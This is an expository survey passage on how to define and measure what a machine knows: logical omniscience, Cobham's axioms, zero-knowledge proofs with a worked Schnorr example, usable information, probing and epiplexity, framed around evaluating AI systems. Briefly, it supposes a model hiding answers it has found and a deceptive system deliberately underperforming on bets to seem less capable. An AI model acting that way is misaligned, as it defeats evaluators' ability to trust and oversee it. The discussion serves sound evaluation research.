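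Rabin's test also shows how closely the approaches depend on each other. If an agent has the number in its data, then on the standard possible-worlds account it already knows whether the number is prime and can learn nothing from a test. Halpern and Pucella therefore need impossible worlds to represent an agent that learns something from the test.

### Counting steps and measuring proofs

In *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, Artemov and Kuznets (2013) object that awareness, impossible worlds and algorithmic knowledge all work as filters, which admit or exclude a statement without measuring how hard it was to reach. A logically omniscient player, for example, would know how to play both tic-tac-toe and chess perfectly from the rules alone. Many people can do this in tic-tac-toe, but nobody can in chess. A modeller can set any of the filters to reproduce this difference, but the filter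 will not explain it. Artemov and Kuznets concede that algorithmic knowledge might explain it if the agent were restricted to algorithms of limited complexity.

A more direct remedy is to count steps of reasoning, as Ho (2001) does in *Resource-Bounded Reasoning about Knowledge*. Level 0 is what the agent already knows, level n is what it can learn in n steps, and a final level covers everything it could ever work out. If each division counts as a step, a model that tries one prime after another knows the factors of 1591 at level 12 but not at level 4. Artemov and Kuznets credit Ho with the idea of using complexity, but point out that knowledge at level n is still partly a claim about what the agent could know, since it might follow a bad line of reasoning, or do nothing, and have no answer after n steps. They also report that Ho's project remained unfinished.

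Their own proposal is a test for logics of knowledge, which they set out in *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem*. Such a logic contains claims of the form "F is known". The test comes in two strengths:

- A logic passes the weaker test if, for every valid claim that F is known, there is a proof of F whose size is at most some fixed polynomial in the size of the claim.
- It passes the stronger test if an algorithm can find a proof of F in a time that is polynomial in the size of the claim.

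The standard logics of knowledge fail both tests, given the usual assumptions in complexity theory. In these logics "F is known" is only one symbol longer than F, so they could pass the weaker test only if every logical truth had a proof not much longer than itself. Passing the stronger test would also require a fast way of finding these proofs. That would imply P = NP, which means that whenever a solution is easy to check it is also easy to find. Nobody has disproved P = NP, but almost all complexity theorists assume it is false.

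Artemov and Kuznets show that another family, justification logics, passes the test. In these logics, a claim of knowledge takes the form "t is a justification for F", where t records the reasoning. A long proof needs a long t, so the claim grows with the proof, and an algorithm can quickly rebuild the proof from t.

The test applies to ways of writing down knowledge, not to agents, so it cannot show what a particular model knows. Evaluators can still learn from it that a claim of knowledge is easier to assess when it comes with the reasons. For example, if a system prints the factors of RSA-896, anyone can check that it knows them. The check doesn't depend on how long the system took to find the factors, but that time matters a great deal for deciding whether the system knew them before it began to search.

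### Knowing how to answer a family of questions

When we ask whether someone knows Spanish or the rules of bridge, Aaronson argues, we are asking whether they have an internal method for answering a large, possibly unlimited, set of questions in a reasonable amount of time. This also explains why having seen a fact before is a poor guide to knowing it. Most people have come across the fact that 91 is composite but may need a moment to recall it, whereas they can agree at once that 83,190 is composite, even though few have ever considered it.

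One might expect omniscience to return in a new form. If an agent knows how to do two things it presumably knows how to do them in sequence, and an agent with enough such combinations might seem able to compute anything. Alan Cobham's work from 1965 shows that this does not follow. Cobham listed axioms for the functions that are feasible to compute, without mentioning computers or running times. In the version that Aaronson gives, the functions take and return whole numbers:

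1. Every constant function is feasible, and so is every function that is zero except at finitely many points.
2. If two functions are feasible, so is the function that returns both their results as a pair.
3. If f and g are feasible, so is f(g(x)), which applies one after the other.
4. Some basic operations are feasible, including addition, multiplication, counting the binary digits of a number, and reading or changing one of those digits. The list also includes the "smash function", which turns a number with n binary digits into 2 raised to the power n².
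5. If f is feasible and never returns a number longer than its input, then applying f repeatedly is feasible too. The number of repetitions is the logarithm (to base 2, rounded down) of some number k supplied with the input.

The last two axioms together determine how many repetitions are allowed. For an input with n digits, the smash function gives a k whose logarithm is n², so the fifth axiom allows n² repetitions. Applying the smash function again allows roughly n⁴, and so on for larger powers of n. Exponentiation is not on the list because raising one ten-digit number to the power of another gives a result with billions of digits.

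The theorem is that the functions obtainable from these axioms are exactly those a computer can calculate in polynomial time. An agent can therefore know how to do everything that follows from the axioms without being able to compute everything. Almost all functions on the whole numbers are outside this set.

This resolves the puzzle about 1591, because the two questions belong to different families and an agent can know how to answer one family but not the other. "Is 43 × 37 equal to 1591?" is a question about whether one number times another equals a third, and multiplication is on Cobham's list. "What are the prime factors of 1591?" is a factoring question, and nobody has a polynomial-time method for factoring on an ordinary computer.

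For any single question, there is a very fast program that prints the right answer. If the question is yes-or-no, for example, a program that always outputs "Yes" or one that always outputs "No" will be correct. The existence of a fast program therefore shows nothing about what an agent knows. Halpern and colleagues address this by requiring the program to be in the agent's state, and Aaronson by requiring it to work for infinitely many questions.

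### New algorithms, ambiguous questions and small boards

One of three objections Aaronson considers is that an agent who already knows how to compute every polynomial-time function could never learn a new algorithm. He replies that an agent can be able to compute a function without knowing it, either because it hasn't found a suitable algorithm or because it has one and doesn't realise what the algorithm computes. A full account would then have to explain how agents know about algorithms. Aaronson still sees progress, because some ignorance can be explained without such an account. For example, people may be unable to factor huge numbers because no fast method exists.

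The reply concedes a lot, because it credits agents with knowing how to do things they have no method for. Testing for primes takes polynomial time, so an agent modelled by Cobham's axioms knows how to do it, even if it has never encountered a method and would take years to discover one. If an undiscovered polynomial-time algorithm for factoring exists, the same agent already knows how to factor. This "latent ability" is close to implicit knowledge, but applies to algorithms rather than facts. The definition by Halpern and colleagues does better here, since an undiscovered algorithm is not part of any agent's state.

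The next objection is that a question belongs to many families, some harder than others. People find it very hard in general to tell whether a large number is composite, but very easy when the number ends in 0. "Is 432,150 composite?" belongs to both families, so a person who notices the final 0 will know the answer, but others may not. Aaronson concludes that knowing the answer to a single question requires having a fast algorithm for some family that contains the question and recognizing that the question belongs to that family.

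The number 1591 belongs to a family of numbers that are easy to factor, because it is a recognizable difference of two squares, 40² − 3². Anyone who notices this can immediately write down its factors, 37 and 43, so a person may know how to factor 1591 without having a general method for factoring. Showing that a model fails at factoring in general therefore does not show that it could not factor 1591.

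The remaining objection is that how running time grows with problem size implies nothing strict about problems of a fixed size. Perfect chess on an n × n board provably takes more than polynomial time, which explains why nobody can play it perfectly for every n. But people play on an 8 × 8 board, where Aaronson puts perfect play at about 10⁶⁰ steps. That number is a constant, so it counts as polynomial. Cobham's axioms therefore give no reason why someone who knows the rules of ordinary chess doesn't also know how to play it perfectly. Aaronson falls back on the general defence of polynomial time, that misleading cases are rare in practice, and accepts the growth rate as an explanation until there is evidence against it.

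That is a reasonable policy for theory, but it does not help much with testing, because every question put to a real system has a fixed size. The axioms cannot distinguish tic-tac-toe from chess, since both are finite, but a limit on the number of steps can. The nine squares of a tic-tac-toe board can be filled in at most 362,880 orders, which a computer can search in a moment, while 10⁶⁰ steps would take about 3 × 10³⁴ years at a billion billion steps per second. A useful limit for an evaluation is therefore likely to be a number of steps or hours rather than a rate of growth.

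Aaronson does not claim to have solved the problem of logical omniscience, and he does not know whether any formal account can both fit what people know and avoid absurd predictions. He compares the result to the physics of black holes, where an extreme case is easier to understand than the ordinary ones. Here, the extreme case is questions that grow without limit.

### Knowledge without laws

Algorithmic knowledge avoids logical omniscience, but it also satisfies almost no other laws of knowledge. Halpern and Pucella prove that without constraints on the algorithm, the only valid principles are those of ordinary propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not"), none of which are specific to knowledge. An agent may know A and know B without knowing "A and B". It may also know both A and "not A", if its algorithm outputs "Yes" to each. Alexander objected to his own notion of quick-knowing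 because a machine could know A and "if A then B" without knowing B. Halpern and colleagues deliberately allow this in their definition.

The lack of laws matters in a safety test. Suppose testers establish that a model knows each of ten steps in making a nerve agent. On an ideal-rationality definition, they can infer that it knows the whole procedure, but on the unconstrained algorithmic definition they have to test that separately. Neither result is satisfactory, because a competent model can combine some of what it knows but not all of it.

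A middle position between logical omniscience and irrationality is hard to find. Artemov and Kuznets explain that even the longest proof consists of simple steps. A rational agent that always takes every simple step open to it will eventually know everything that follows from what it knows, but an agent that sometimes fails to take one looks irrational. They conclude that no agent can be both fully rational in this sense and free of logical omniscience, and that the difference between the two has to be quantitative. A limit on the number of steps makes it quantitative, but the choice of limit may look arbitrary.

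Some laws still hold under Cobham's axioms, such as the rule that an agent who knows how to do two things knows how to do one after the other. But these laws are about abilities, and they hold without exception only when the questions can be of any size. An agent with a fixed amount of time may be able to do either task but not both.

The definition by Halpern and colleagues is therefore the more useful of the two for judging a particular system, provided that the evaluator states the budget and remembers that an unsound algorithm yields beliefs rather than knowledge. It correctly separates a model that cannot find the factors from one that finds them and prints something else, because A(φ, ℓ) is the output of the model's internal algorithm, not the answer it gives the user. But the definition includes no procedure for finding out which algorithm a system has, and a model that hides the factors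 may print exactly what one that cannot find them would.

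## What does cryptography count as knowing?

Cryptographers often have to establish what a machine knows without trusting its outputs. For example, a login server has to check that a user's device holds a secret key, while an impostor's program will send whatever seems likely to pass the check. The server should not learn the key itself. Cryptographers' definitions of knowledge for such cases refer to computational limits and, unlike the definition of algorithmic knowledge, come with a procedure for extracting the knowledge.

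### Conversations that convey nothing

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, asked how much a person learns from a proof besides the truth of what it proves. On their account, a message conveys knowledge only if it contains the result of a computation that the receiver could not feasibly have done alone (in polynomial time, with random choices allowed). If Alice sends Bob 100 random bits, he has received 100 bits of information but no knowledge, because he could have generated random bits himself by tossing coins.

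Prime factors are the opposite case. Suppose Alice sends Bob the prime factors of a very long number he already has. In information theory, he gains nothing, because the number already determines its factors. Goldreich and Petrank (1997), in *Quantifying Knowledge Complexity*, point out that he still gains a lot, because he can now do many things he could not do before.

Goldwasser and her colleagues contrasted their 1985 account of knowledge with the possible-worlds account, in which everyone has unlimited computing power and lacks only facts that others have witnessed, such as how a coin landed. They observed that scientists, by contrast, all have access to nature but have limited resources. On the 1985 account, knowledge is therefore always relative to a stated model of computation with stated resources.

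Their example is a reporter deciding whether to telephone a police officer about a crime. If the reporter could sit at a typewriter and make up conversations with the same probabilities as real ones with the officer, the call is not worth making. In the formal version, a polynomial-time program called a simulator replaces the reporter at the typewriter. A conversation conveys zero knowledge if a simulator, with no access to the other party, can produce transcripts that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from real ones. This must hold even if the reporter is dishonest and asks trick questions. In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier (the party who needs convincing) learns only that the statement is true.

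The test for similarity also depends on a computational limit. Theorists use the same test for randomness, treating a computer-generated sequence as random if no efficient procedure can distinguish it from coin tosses. Goldreich (2019) concludes in *On the Impact of Cryptography on Complexity Theory* that randomness in this sense depends on the observer and is not a property of the sequence itself.

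Measuring knowledge turned out to be harder than defining its absence. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed counting it in bits, based on how closely a simulator could imitate the real conversation, but later dropped the measure as inadequate. Goldreich and Petrank explain that, by this measure, a prover who reveals the full solution to a hard problem half the time, and otherwise sends nothing, conveys at most one bit. So does a prover who only announces whether a solution exists. Goldreich and Petrank prefer to count the bits a helper would have to send Bob for him to compute everything he could by talking to Alice. By this count, a yes-or-no answer conveys at most one bit, although enough answers to well-chosen questions can give Bob a whole factorisation.

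### Schnorr's protocol in small numbers

Zero knowledge concerns what the verifier learns, while a proof of knowledge concerns what the prover already knows. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, gives Schnorr's protocol as a simple example with both properties. The protocol uses modular arithmetic, in which only remainders matter.

Take the public numbers p = 23 and g = 2. The powers of 2, as remainders after division by 23, are 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, 1, and then they repeat. Since the cycle has eleven members, 2 has "order 11", and exponents matter only up to multiples of 11. The prover's secret is x = 7, and the matching public value is y = 2⁷ = 13. Working back from 13 to 7 is called finding a discrete logarithm, and cryptographers assume that this is infeasible when the numbers are hundreds of digits long. A run goes as follows:

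1. The prover picks a random number k, called a nonce, and sends t = 2ᵏ. With k = 3, t is 8.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge c between 0 and 10, say 2.
3. The prover replies with s = k + cx, modulo 11. Here 3 + 2 × 7 = 17, so s is 6.
4. The verifier accepts if 2ˢ and t × yᶜ have the same remainder modulo 23. Here 2⁶ = 64 and 8 × 13² = 1352, and both leave 18.

Anyone can forge a transcript of such a run by working backwards. A forger could choose the challenge 4 and the reply 1, then calculate that t has to be 18. The check succeeds because 18 × 13⁴ leaves a remainder of 2, which is 2¹. Forged transcripts occur with exactly the same probabilities as real ones, so a real transcript gives the verifier nothing new. A live run is convincing only because the prover has to send t before seeing the challenge.

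This simulation assumes that the verifier picks the challenge at random. A dishonest verifier might choose it based on t. The simulator can then guess the challenge, work out t, and start again whenever the guess is wrong. With eleven possible challenges, it needs eleven attempts on average. With very many possible challenges, this would take far too long, so a guarantee against dishonest verifiers requires either a small range of challenges or a more careful design.

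An extractor gets the secret by rerunning the prover. It sends the challenge 2 and receives the reply 6, as before. It then resets the prover to the moment just after it sent t = 8, with the same nonce, and sends the challenge 5. The prover now replies with 3 + 5 × 7 = 38, which is 5 modulo 11. The extractor has two equations, both modulo 11:

6 = k + 2x

5 = k + 5x

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the nonce and leaves 1 = −3x modulo 11. The solution is x = 7, because −3 × 7 = −21, which is 1 more than a multiple of 11.

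The verifier cannot do this, because it cannot reset the prover and a careful prover never uses a nonce twice. The same protocol can therefore hide the secret from the verifier and still be good evidence that the prover has it.

### What an extractor has to achieve

Feige, Fiat and Shamir gave an early formal definition of proofs of knowledge in *Zero Knowledge Proofs of Identity*, for schemes in which people identify themselves by proving that they know something. Bellare and Goldreich argued in *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (1992) that the usual definitions were too weak for many later applications, because they required nothing of the extractor when a prover succeeded too rarely.

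In Bellare and Goldreich's definition, one extractor has to work for every prover and every input. It can use the prover only by choosing a conversation so far and reading what the prover would send next. If the prover convinces the verifier with probability p, the extractor must find the secret within an expected number of steps of at most

(a fixed power of the input's length) / (p − κ)

where κ, the knowledge error, is roughly the chance that the verifier accepts a prover who does not know the secret. The definition applies whenever p is greater than κ, and extraction may take longer as the two get closer.

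In the small Schnorr example κ is 1/11, since a prover without the secret can guess one challenge and prepare t to fit it, just as the simulator does. A prover who succeeds more often than that must be able to answer two different challenges after sending the same t, and x can be computed from those two answers. Repeating the protocol six times in a row reduces the error to about one in 1.8 million.

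The same extractor must work for all inputs. Otherwise, a program that prints the secret for one public value would count as an extractor, whether or not the prover knew the secret.

Bellare and Goldreich do not let the extractor see the prover's private data or random choices, because they want to capture only the knowledge that the interaction demonstrates. A prover who knows the secret but refuses to answer challenges demonstrates nothing, so a failed extraction is not evidence that the prover doesn't know it.

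Goldwasser and colleagues had sketched a broader notion. They imagined a machine that picks two primes at random, multiplies them, erases the primes and outputs the product. On their informal definition, the machine knows the factors if an observer who monitored the whole computation, including its random inputs, could use the machine to compute them, if necessary by changing its memory and running it again. The observer can do this by repeating the random choices, so the machine knows the factors. The two definitions correspond to two kinds of access that testers may have to an AI system. Some testers can only send prompts, while others can also read and alter the system's internal states, for instance with probes.

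### Knowing a value and not leaking one

A Schnorr prover claims to know a value, but definitions of knowledge in logic usually concern knowing that a statement is true. *Relative Knowledge and Belief* (Fischer and Zuck, 1987) extends these definitions to values using a "knowledge generator", an efficient algorithm that takes the information available to an agent and outputs either a correct value or "?". For example, an agent knows a prime factor of a number, relative to a given generator, if the generator outputs one.

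Fischer and Zuck point out that replacing the value with a series of statements about its digits would not work when more than one value is correct. For example, an agent might know that a prime factor of 1591 starts with 3 (37) and that one ends with 3 (43), but combining these digits gives 33, which is not a factor.

Their definition also allows accidental knowledge. Finding square roots modulo the product of two large primes is believed to be infeasible, but a prover may happen to have a root of the given number stored on a secret tape. A generator can square the stored number, output the stored number if its square matches the given one, and output "?" otherwise. The prover then knows this root without having a general method for finding roots.

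Fischer and Zuck left open how to express in their logic what the verifier does not gain. Halpern, Moses and Tuttle (1988), in *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Zero Knowledge*, addressed this with a notion they called practical knowledge, which allows for limited computation and a small chance of error. They showed that a prover in a zero-knowledge proof does not leak practical knowledge of any fact except the one at issue, and extended the result to knowledge of how to compute something, such as a factorisation. *An epistemic characterization of zero knowledge* (2009) supplied a formula that holds exactly when a proof is zero-knowledge, which the 1988 paper had not found. Roughly, the formula requires that the verifier already knew at the start how to find anything it knows how to find after the conversation.

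### Counting the computation actually used

Polynomial time is a generous limit, and Pass (2006), in *A Precise Computational Approach to Knowledge*, objects that it measures what players could compute instead of what they do compute. His example is a verifier that takes n steps in 99% of conversations and n⁵⁰ steps in the rest, where n is the length of the input. A simulator that always takes n⁵⁰ steps meets the usual definition, and even stricter versions that compare the simulator's running time with the verifier's slowest run. But if n is 10, the verifier nearly always obtains its transcript in 10 steps while the simulator takes 10⁵⁰, so the verifier has gained something by talking to the prover.

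Pass notes that this happens with a well-known simulator, which reruns the verifier n² times, so at least one run is almost certain to be slow. If n is 30, the chance that no run is slow is about one in 8,500.

Precise zero knowledge requires the simulator to reproduce each transcript in about the time the verifier spent on it, for example at most twice as long. Similarly, in a precise proof of knowledge, a prover that spends t steps convincing the verifier in a particular conversation must be able to compute the secret in, say, 2t steps. Pass's definitions are also meaningful for easy problems. A researcher might find one correlation in a public database with n⁵ steps of work and want to prove it exists without making other correlations easier to find. The usual definition doesn't protect those other correlations, because it disregards any polynomial amount of work.

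The stricter standard is hard to meet. Pass proves that if the simulator can use the verifier only as a black box, precise zero-knowledge proofs exist only for trivial problems. His constructions avoid this by having the simulator learn a little about how long the verifier tends to run.

The idea suggests how to treat a model that has time for the twelve divisions needed to factor 1591 but stops after four. The model knew the factors if we count everything it had time to compute, but not if we count only what it could compute with twice the work it did, since eight divisions get only as far as 19. By the second standard, however, a model that stopped after six would count as knowing them, so the verdict depends on the multiple the evaluator allows, and nothing in the theory justifies choosing two.

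### Waterfalls and the work of interpretation

Extraction is evidence about the prover only if the extractor could not have found the secret alone. The small Schnorr example fails this condition because there are only eleven exponents to try, so an extractor could find 7 without a prover. With numbers of realistic size, the extractor can still compute the secret from two replies with a subtraction and a division, but finding it from the public value alone is supposed to be infeasible.

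The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle have both given versions of an argument about waterfalls that shows what happens without this condition. The laws of physics take each possible initial state of a waterfall to a different final state. Someone could label the initial states with chess positions and the final states with good replies, and then describe the waterfall as playing chess. Under other labels, the same waterfall would be factoring numbers. The argument concludes that what a computation is about, if anything, depends on an outside observer.

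Aaronson replies that to use the waterfall to choose a move, someone would need an efficient way to turn a chess position into the waterfall's initial state and to read a move off its final state. He conjectures that for any program that plays chess with the waterfall's help, another program could play equally well without it, using similar amounts of time and memory. If he is right, the person assigning the labels does all the computation needed to choose the moves. The conjecture is unproven, but it gives a reason not to attribute chess to the waterfall that doesn't depend on anyone's point of view.

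Complexity theorists met the same difficulty when they tried to define the hardest problems in P, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. They wanted to call a problem P-complete if a procedure with access to its answers could solve every other problem in P. But if the procedure can run in polynomial time, every problem in P qualifies, because the procedure can ignore the answers and solve the other problem unaided. Theorists therefore restrict the procedure, often by giving it a working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, so that a million-bit input allows a small multiple of twenty bits. Aaronson concludes more generally that a claim that two computations are equivalent is empty unless someone can demonstrate it by means too weak to solve the problems themselves.

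The same rule applies to extractors. A tester with time for twelve divisions can "extract" the factors of 1591 from any system, even a waterfall. But factoring RSA-896 took about 30 GPU-years, so if a tester had obtained its factors from a system using only a minute's computation, before anyone had published them, the system must have supplied them.

Even if a weak extractor succeeds, the system may not have had the answer before the test began. A prover that has no stored secret but can compute discrete logarithms very quickly will pass Schnorr's test, and the extractor will recover x from its replies. Bellare and Goldreich accept this result because they think it makes sense to attribute knowledge to machines with unlimited time. On Pass's definition the prover also counts as knowing x, but the claim includes the time it spent. A tester who wants to know what a system had already worked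 out must therefore limit the system's computation during the test as well as the extractor's.

### Beliefs that the interpreter does not supply

Paul Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) applies a similar condition to beliefs. Christiano wants to define when a question-answering system, such as a large team of people, is better informed than another computation, so that the system could oversee it. This requires attributing beliefs to a program that may not answer questions in any human language. An observer might decode the program's outputs, infer what a chess program believes about a position by assuming that it is trying to win, or ask how a program's output would have differed if the facts had been different.

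Christiano allows any reasonable procedure for ascribing beliefs, even if several give conflicting results for the same program. The main requirement is that the procedure must not do the difficult computation itself. For example, a procedure that factored numbers and then credited a waterfall with the results would not be reasonable. If such procedures were allowed, they could credit any computation with answers that no limited team could reach.

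The next step is to say when one set of beliefs, E₁, is better informed than another, E₂. It would be too much to ask that E₁ be closer to the truth on every question, because true information can move a belief in the wrong direction. Suppose a face-down card is the queen of hearts. Someone who learns that it is red will raise their credence that it is a diamond from 1/4 to 1/2, which is further from the truth. Christiano instead compares the two from the point of view of a third set of beliefs, E. From that point of view, E₁ dominates E₂ if the following holds for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple property Φ of the two sets of beliefs:

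E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

Here E[X | Φ] is the value that someone with beliefs E expects X to have after learning Φ. In other words, this person continues to trust E₁ whatever they learn about E₁ and E₂. Suppose they learn that the team gives a number a 0.9 chance of being prime and a program gives it 0.2. If the team's beliefs dominate the program's, the person will adopt 0.9, because they expect the team to have already considered anything useful in the program's estimate. A system is "ascription universal" if, given resources suited to the computation it is judging, its beliefs dominate any that a reasonable procedure would ascribe to that computation.

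Christiano's condition is much less exact than the cryptographic one. Cryptographers can state what an extractor may do and how many steps it may take, whereas Christiano uses examples to show which ascriptions are reasonable. Dominance also depends on E, so two evaluators who start from different beliefs may disagree about whether a team is well enough informed to oversee a program.

### Unproved assumptions

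To show that an extractor could not do its task alone, we need some idea of how hard the task is, and the hardness of discrete logarithms, like that of factoring, is an unproved assumption. Extraction does not depend on this assumption, because two Schnorr replies are enough to compute the secret even if discrete logarithms are easy. But if they are easy, we can no longer infer that the extractor needed the prover. Goldwasser and colleagues accepted in 1985 that further analysis might show that some supposedly hard problems can be solved efficiently.

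New methods sometimes weaken such assumptions. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an AI-assisted attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme, though it does not affect any system in use. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 may or may not concern discrete logarithms, since the announcement names no algorithms. However, their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says that the weaknesses "have always existed".

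That last point affects how an evaluator should state the limit on an extractor. Suppose the limit is "anything that runs in polynomial time", and someone later discovers a fast method for a problem that everyone had thought hard. Earlier extractions then lose their value as evidence, because an extractor within that limit could have solved the problem alone. The evidence survives if the evaluator recorded what the extractor actually did, because an extractor that only subtracted two replies and divided did not compute a discrete logarithm by itself, even if someone later finds a fast way to do so.

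## How much of the information inside a network is usable?

An extractor tests for one secret, which a program either has or lacks. A neural network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, may carry thousands of facts, some much easier to extract than others. Researchers therefore want a measure of how much the activations reveal about each fact.

Information theory has an obvious candidate. Claude Shannon's entropy, H, measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss whose result is certain has an entropy of 0. The mutual information between X and Y is the average amount by which learning X reduces the uncertainty about Y:

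I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Mutual information overestimates what a limited system knows. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computation could decrypt them. Mutual information is therefore a measure suited to ideally rational agents, and using it to define knowledge brings back the problem of logical omniscience.

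### A rock, a camera and a sinking ship

*Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (Flint, 2021) is the first in a series of posts in which Flint looks for a physical definition of knowledge that would let an observer find out what an AI system knows by examining its internals. Flint does not want to rely on the system's answers, or even its bets, because a deceptive system might lose money on purpose to seem less capable.

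Mutual information fails as a definition of knowledge because almost everything has it. Light from the surroundings alters electrons in the surface of a rock, so the rock's exact state is correlated with what happened nearby. Counting only digital states, such as the bits in a computer's memory, would exclude the rock, but it would also imply that a video camera that never stops recording knows more than a person does. Flint would be alarmed to find that a robot vacuum cleaner had built a sophisticated model of human psychology, and much less alarmed to find that it had stored videos of people. Yet anything the vacuum computes from the videos has at most as much mutual information with human psychology as the videos themselves.

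One reader of Flint's first post defended defining knowledge as mutual information, and accepted that the rock therefore does have the knowledge, for anyone able to examine it in enough detail. This is consistent, but under that definition a rock in a chemist's garden also knows some chemistry, so an evaluator who reports that a model knows some chemistry has not distinguished the model from the rock.

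Another option is to define knowledge by its effect on action. Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, imagines a computer-driven go-kart that plans each turn using a camera. If someone swapped a right turn for a left one just as the go-kart entered it, the go-kart would do worse than if it had seen the left turn coming, because it had already committed to a plan. A go-kart that drives straight until it hits a wall would do equally well either way, even if it saved all its sensor data to a disk. By this test, the first go-kart knows about the turn and the second does not, which is correct. But the test fails for a ship whose crew draws an accurate map of a coastline and then sinks before anyone uses the map. Flint thinks it would be strange to deny that the map was knowledge, and the series ends without a definition.

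The map differs from the rock in how much work it takes to read, and neither mutual information nor the go-kart test measures that.

### Information for a limited reader

Xu and colleagues measure information relative to a set of predictors, V, that a reader is able to use. Each predictor f takes X and gives a probability to every possible value of Y. Its surprise is −log₂ of the probability that it gave to the true value, so a probability of one half costs 1 bit and certainty in the truth costs nothing. The definitions are:

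H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average surprise that any predictor in V can achieve when given X

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

The second quantity is the usable information that X provides about Y. It equals Shannon's mutual information if V contains every possible predictor. V must allow the reader to ignore X, so usable information is never negative.

A two-bit example shows how strongly usable information depends on V. Let A and B be independent random bits, and let Y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A and B together determine Y, so they have 1 bit of mutual information with it. Suppose the reader can use only logistic predictors. These multiply each input by a weight, add the results and a constant to get a score s, and give Y = 1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

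An accurate predictor would give high scores when the bits differ and low scores when they match. But the scores for (0,1) and (1,0) have the same total as the scores for (0,0) and (1,1), because each total includes each weight once and the constant twice. Raising one total therefore raises the other equally. The predictor does best by giving every case a score of 0, which means a probability of one half and a surprise of 1 bit. It could do the same without the two bits as input, so the usable information is 0.

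If the reader also receives the product AB as an input, the predictor can use the score

s = k(2A + 2B − 4AB − 1)

which is k when the bits differ and −k when they match. The average surprise is about 0.45 bits for k = 1 and about 0.01 bits for k = 5, so the usable information approaches 1 bit as k grows.

The product contains nothing new, since it can be calculated from A and B. The data processing inequality, a theorem of Shannon's information theory, implies that such a calculation cannot add mutual information. But it can add usable information if the reader could not have done the calculation, and decrypting a file can add usable information for the same reason. Usable information can also be much greater in one direction than in the other. If V contains every polynomial-time predictor, and factoring is as hard as it seems, two large primes provide far more usable information about their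 product than the product provides about them.

The drawback of this realism is that the result depends on V, which someone has to choose. The same two bits provide no usable information about Y to one reader and a full bit to a slightly better one, and both figures are correct.

### Conditional probing

Researchers can estimate usable information with a probe, a small predictor trained to read some property from a network's activations. The kind of predictor they choose determines V, and the probe's average surprise on new examples estimates H_V.

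This account answers an argument that probing is pointless. A network computes its activations from the sentence it receives, so they cannot have more mutual information with a property, such as a word's part of speech, than the sentence has. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) reply in *Conditional probing* that probes are not meant to measure mutual information. If someone assigned a different whole number to every sentence, the numbers would have as much mutual information with any property as the activations of the language model BERT. But the activations are more useful because BERT has made the property easier to read from them.

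To find out what a network adds, researchers usually train one probe on the activations and another on a baseline, such as the word by itself, and subtract the second score from the first. The result can mislead if the two sources contain different parts of the answer. Suppose the activations encode the part of speech only for ambiguous words such as "run". Most words are not ambiguous, so the baseline scores higher and the difference is negative, even though the activations contain something that the baseline lacks. In conditional probing, both probes receive the baseline and only one also receives the activations:

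I_V(activations → Y | baseline) = H_V(Y | baseline) − H_V(Y | baseline and activations)

For the language model ELMo, the usual method gave 0.20 bits of information about part of speech in one layer and 0.16 in the next. With conditional probing, Hewitt and colleagues obtained 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent loss between the layers was therefore information that the word alone provided. An evaluator testing what a model knows could use the text of the question as the baseline, to separate the model's contribution from what the question reveals.

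### Structure and apparent randomness

Usable information is always about some chosen Y. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, instead measure how much an observer with limited time can learn from a body of data as a whole. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, they look for the one that gives the shortest total description of the data X. The total includes the length of the program, |P|, and the average number of bits needed to specify the data with the program's help:

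P* = the program that minimises |P| + average of log₂(1/P(X))

Epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|

Time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = average of log₂(1/P*(X))

Epiplexity is the structure that the observer can learn, and time-bounded entropy is whatever still looks random to it. For example, by Shannon's measure, a computer-generated sequence that passes every efficient test of randomness contains no more information than the short random seed it was computed from. But Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a polynomial-time observer, such a sequence has almost the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

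Their main demonstration uses cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, so eight bits are enough to specify one. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, using 100 million tokens (small units of text) of data for each of three rules:

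| Rule | What the models learned | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Near-perfect prediction, quickly | Low | Low |
| 30 | Nothing | Low | High |
| 54 | More and more as training continued | High | Medium |

How much an observer can learn from data therefore depends on more than the length of the program that produced the data. One comparison of real data used a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games. A set of small images had the least, although it contained the most information in total. More than 99% of that information, such as the exact values of pixels, was random to the models.

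These figures are estimates, because nobody can search through all programs. A simple method uses the area between a network's training loss curve and its final loss. It typically gives values several times larger than a more rigorous method, though the two rank datasets similarly.

Epiplexity gives little indication of whether a network knows any particular thing, since it counts structure regardless of content. A higher value doesn't always mean better understanding either. In another experiment with rule 54, as the models received more computation, epiplexity rose and then dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues think that beyond a certain budget the models could apply the short rule step by step and no longer needed a large collection of approximate patterns.

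### Facts a model recognises but does not produce

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether language models hold more factual knowledge than they express. They define knowledge of a fact by how well a scoring method ranks possible answers to a question about it:

K = the share of pairs, each made up of a correct and an incorrect answer, in which the correct one scores higher

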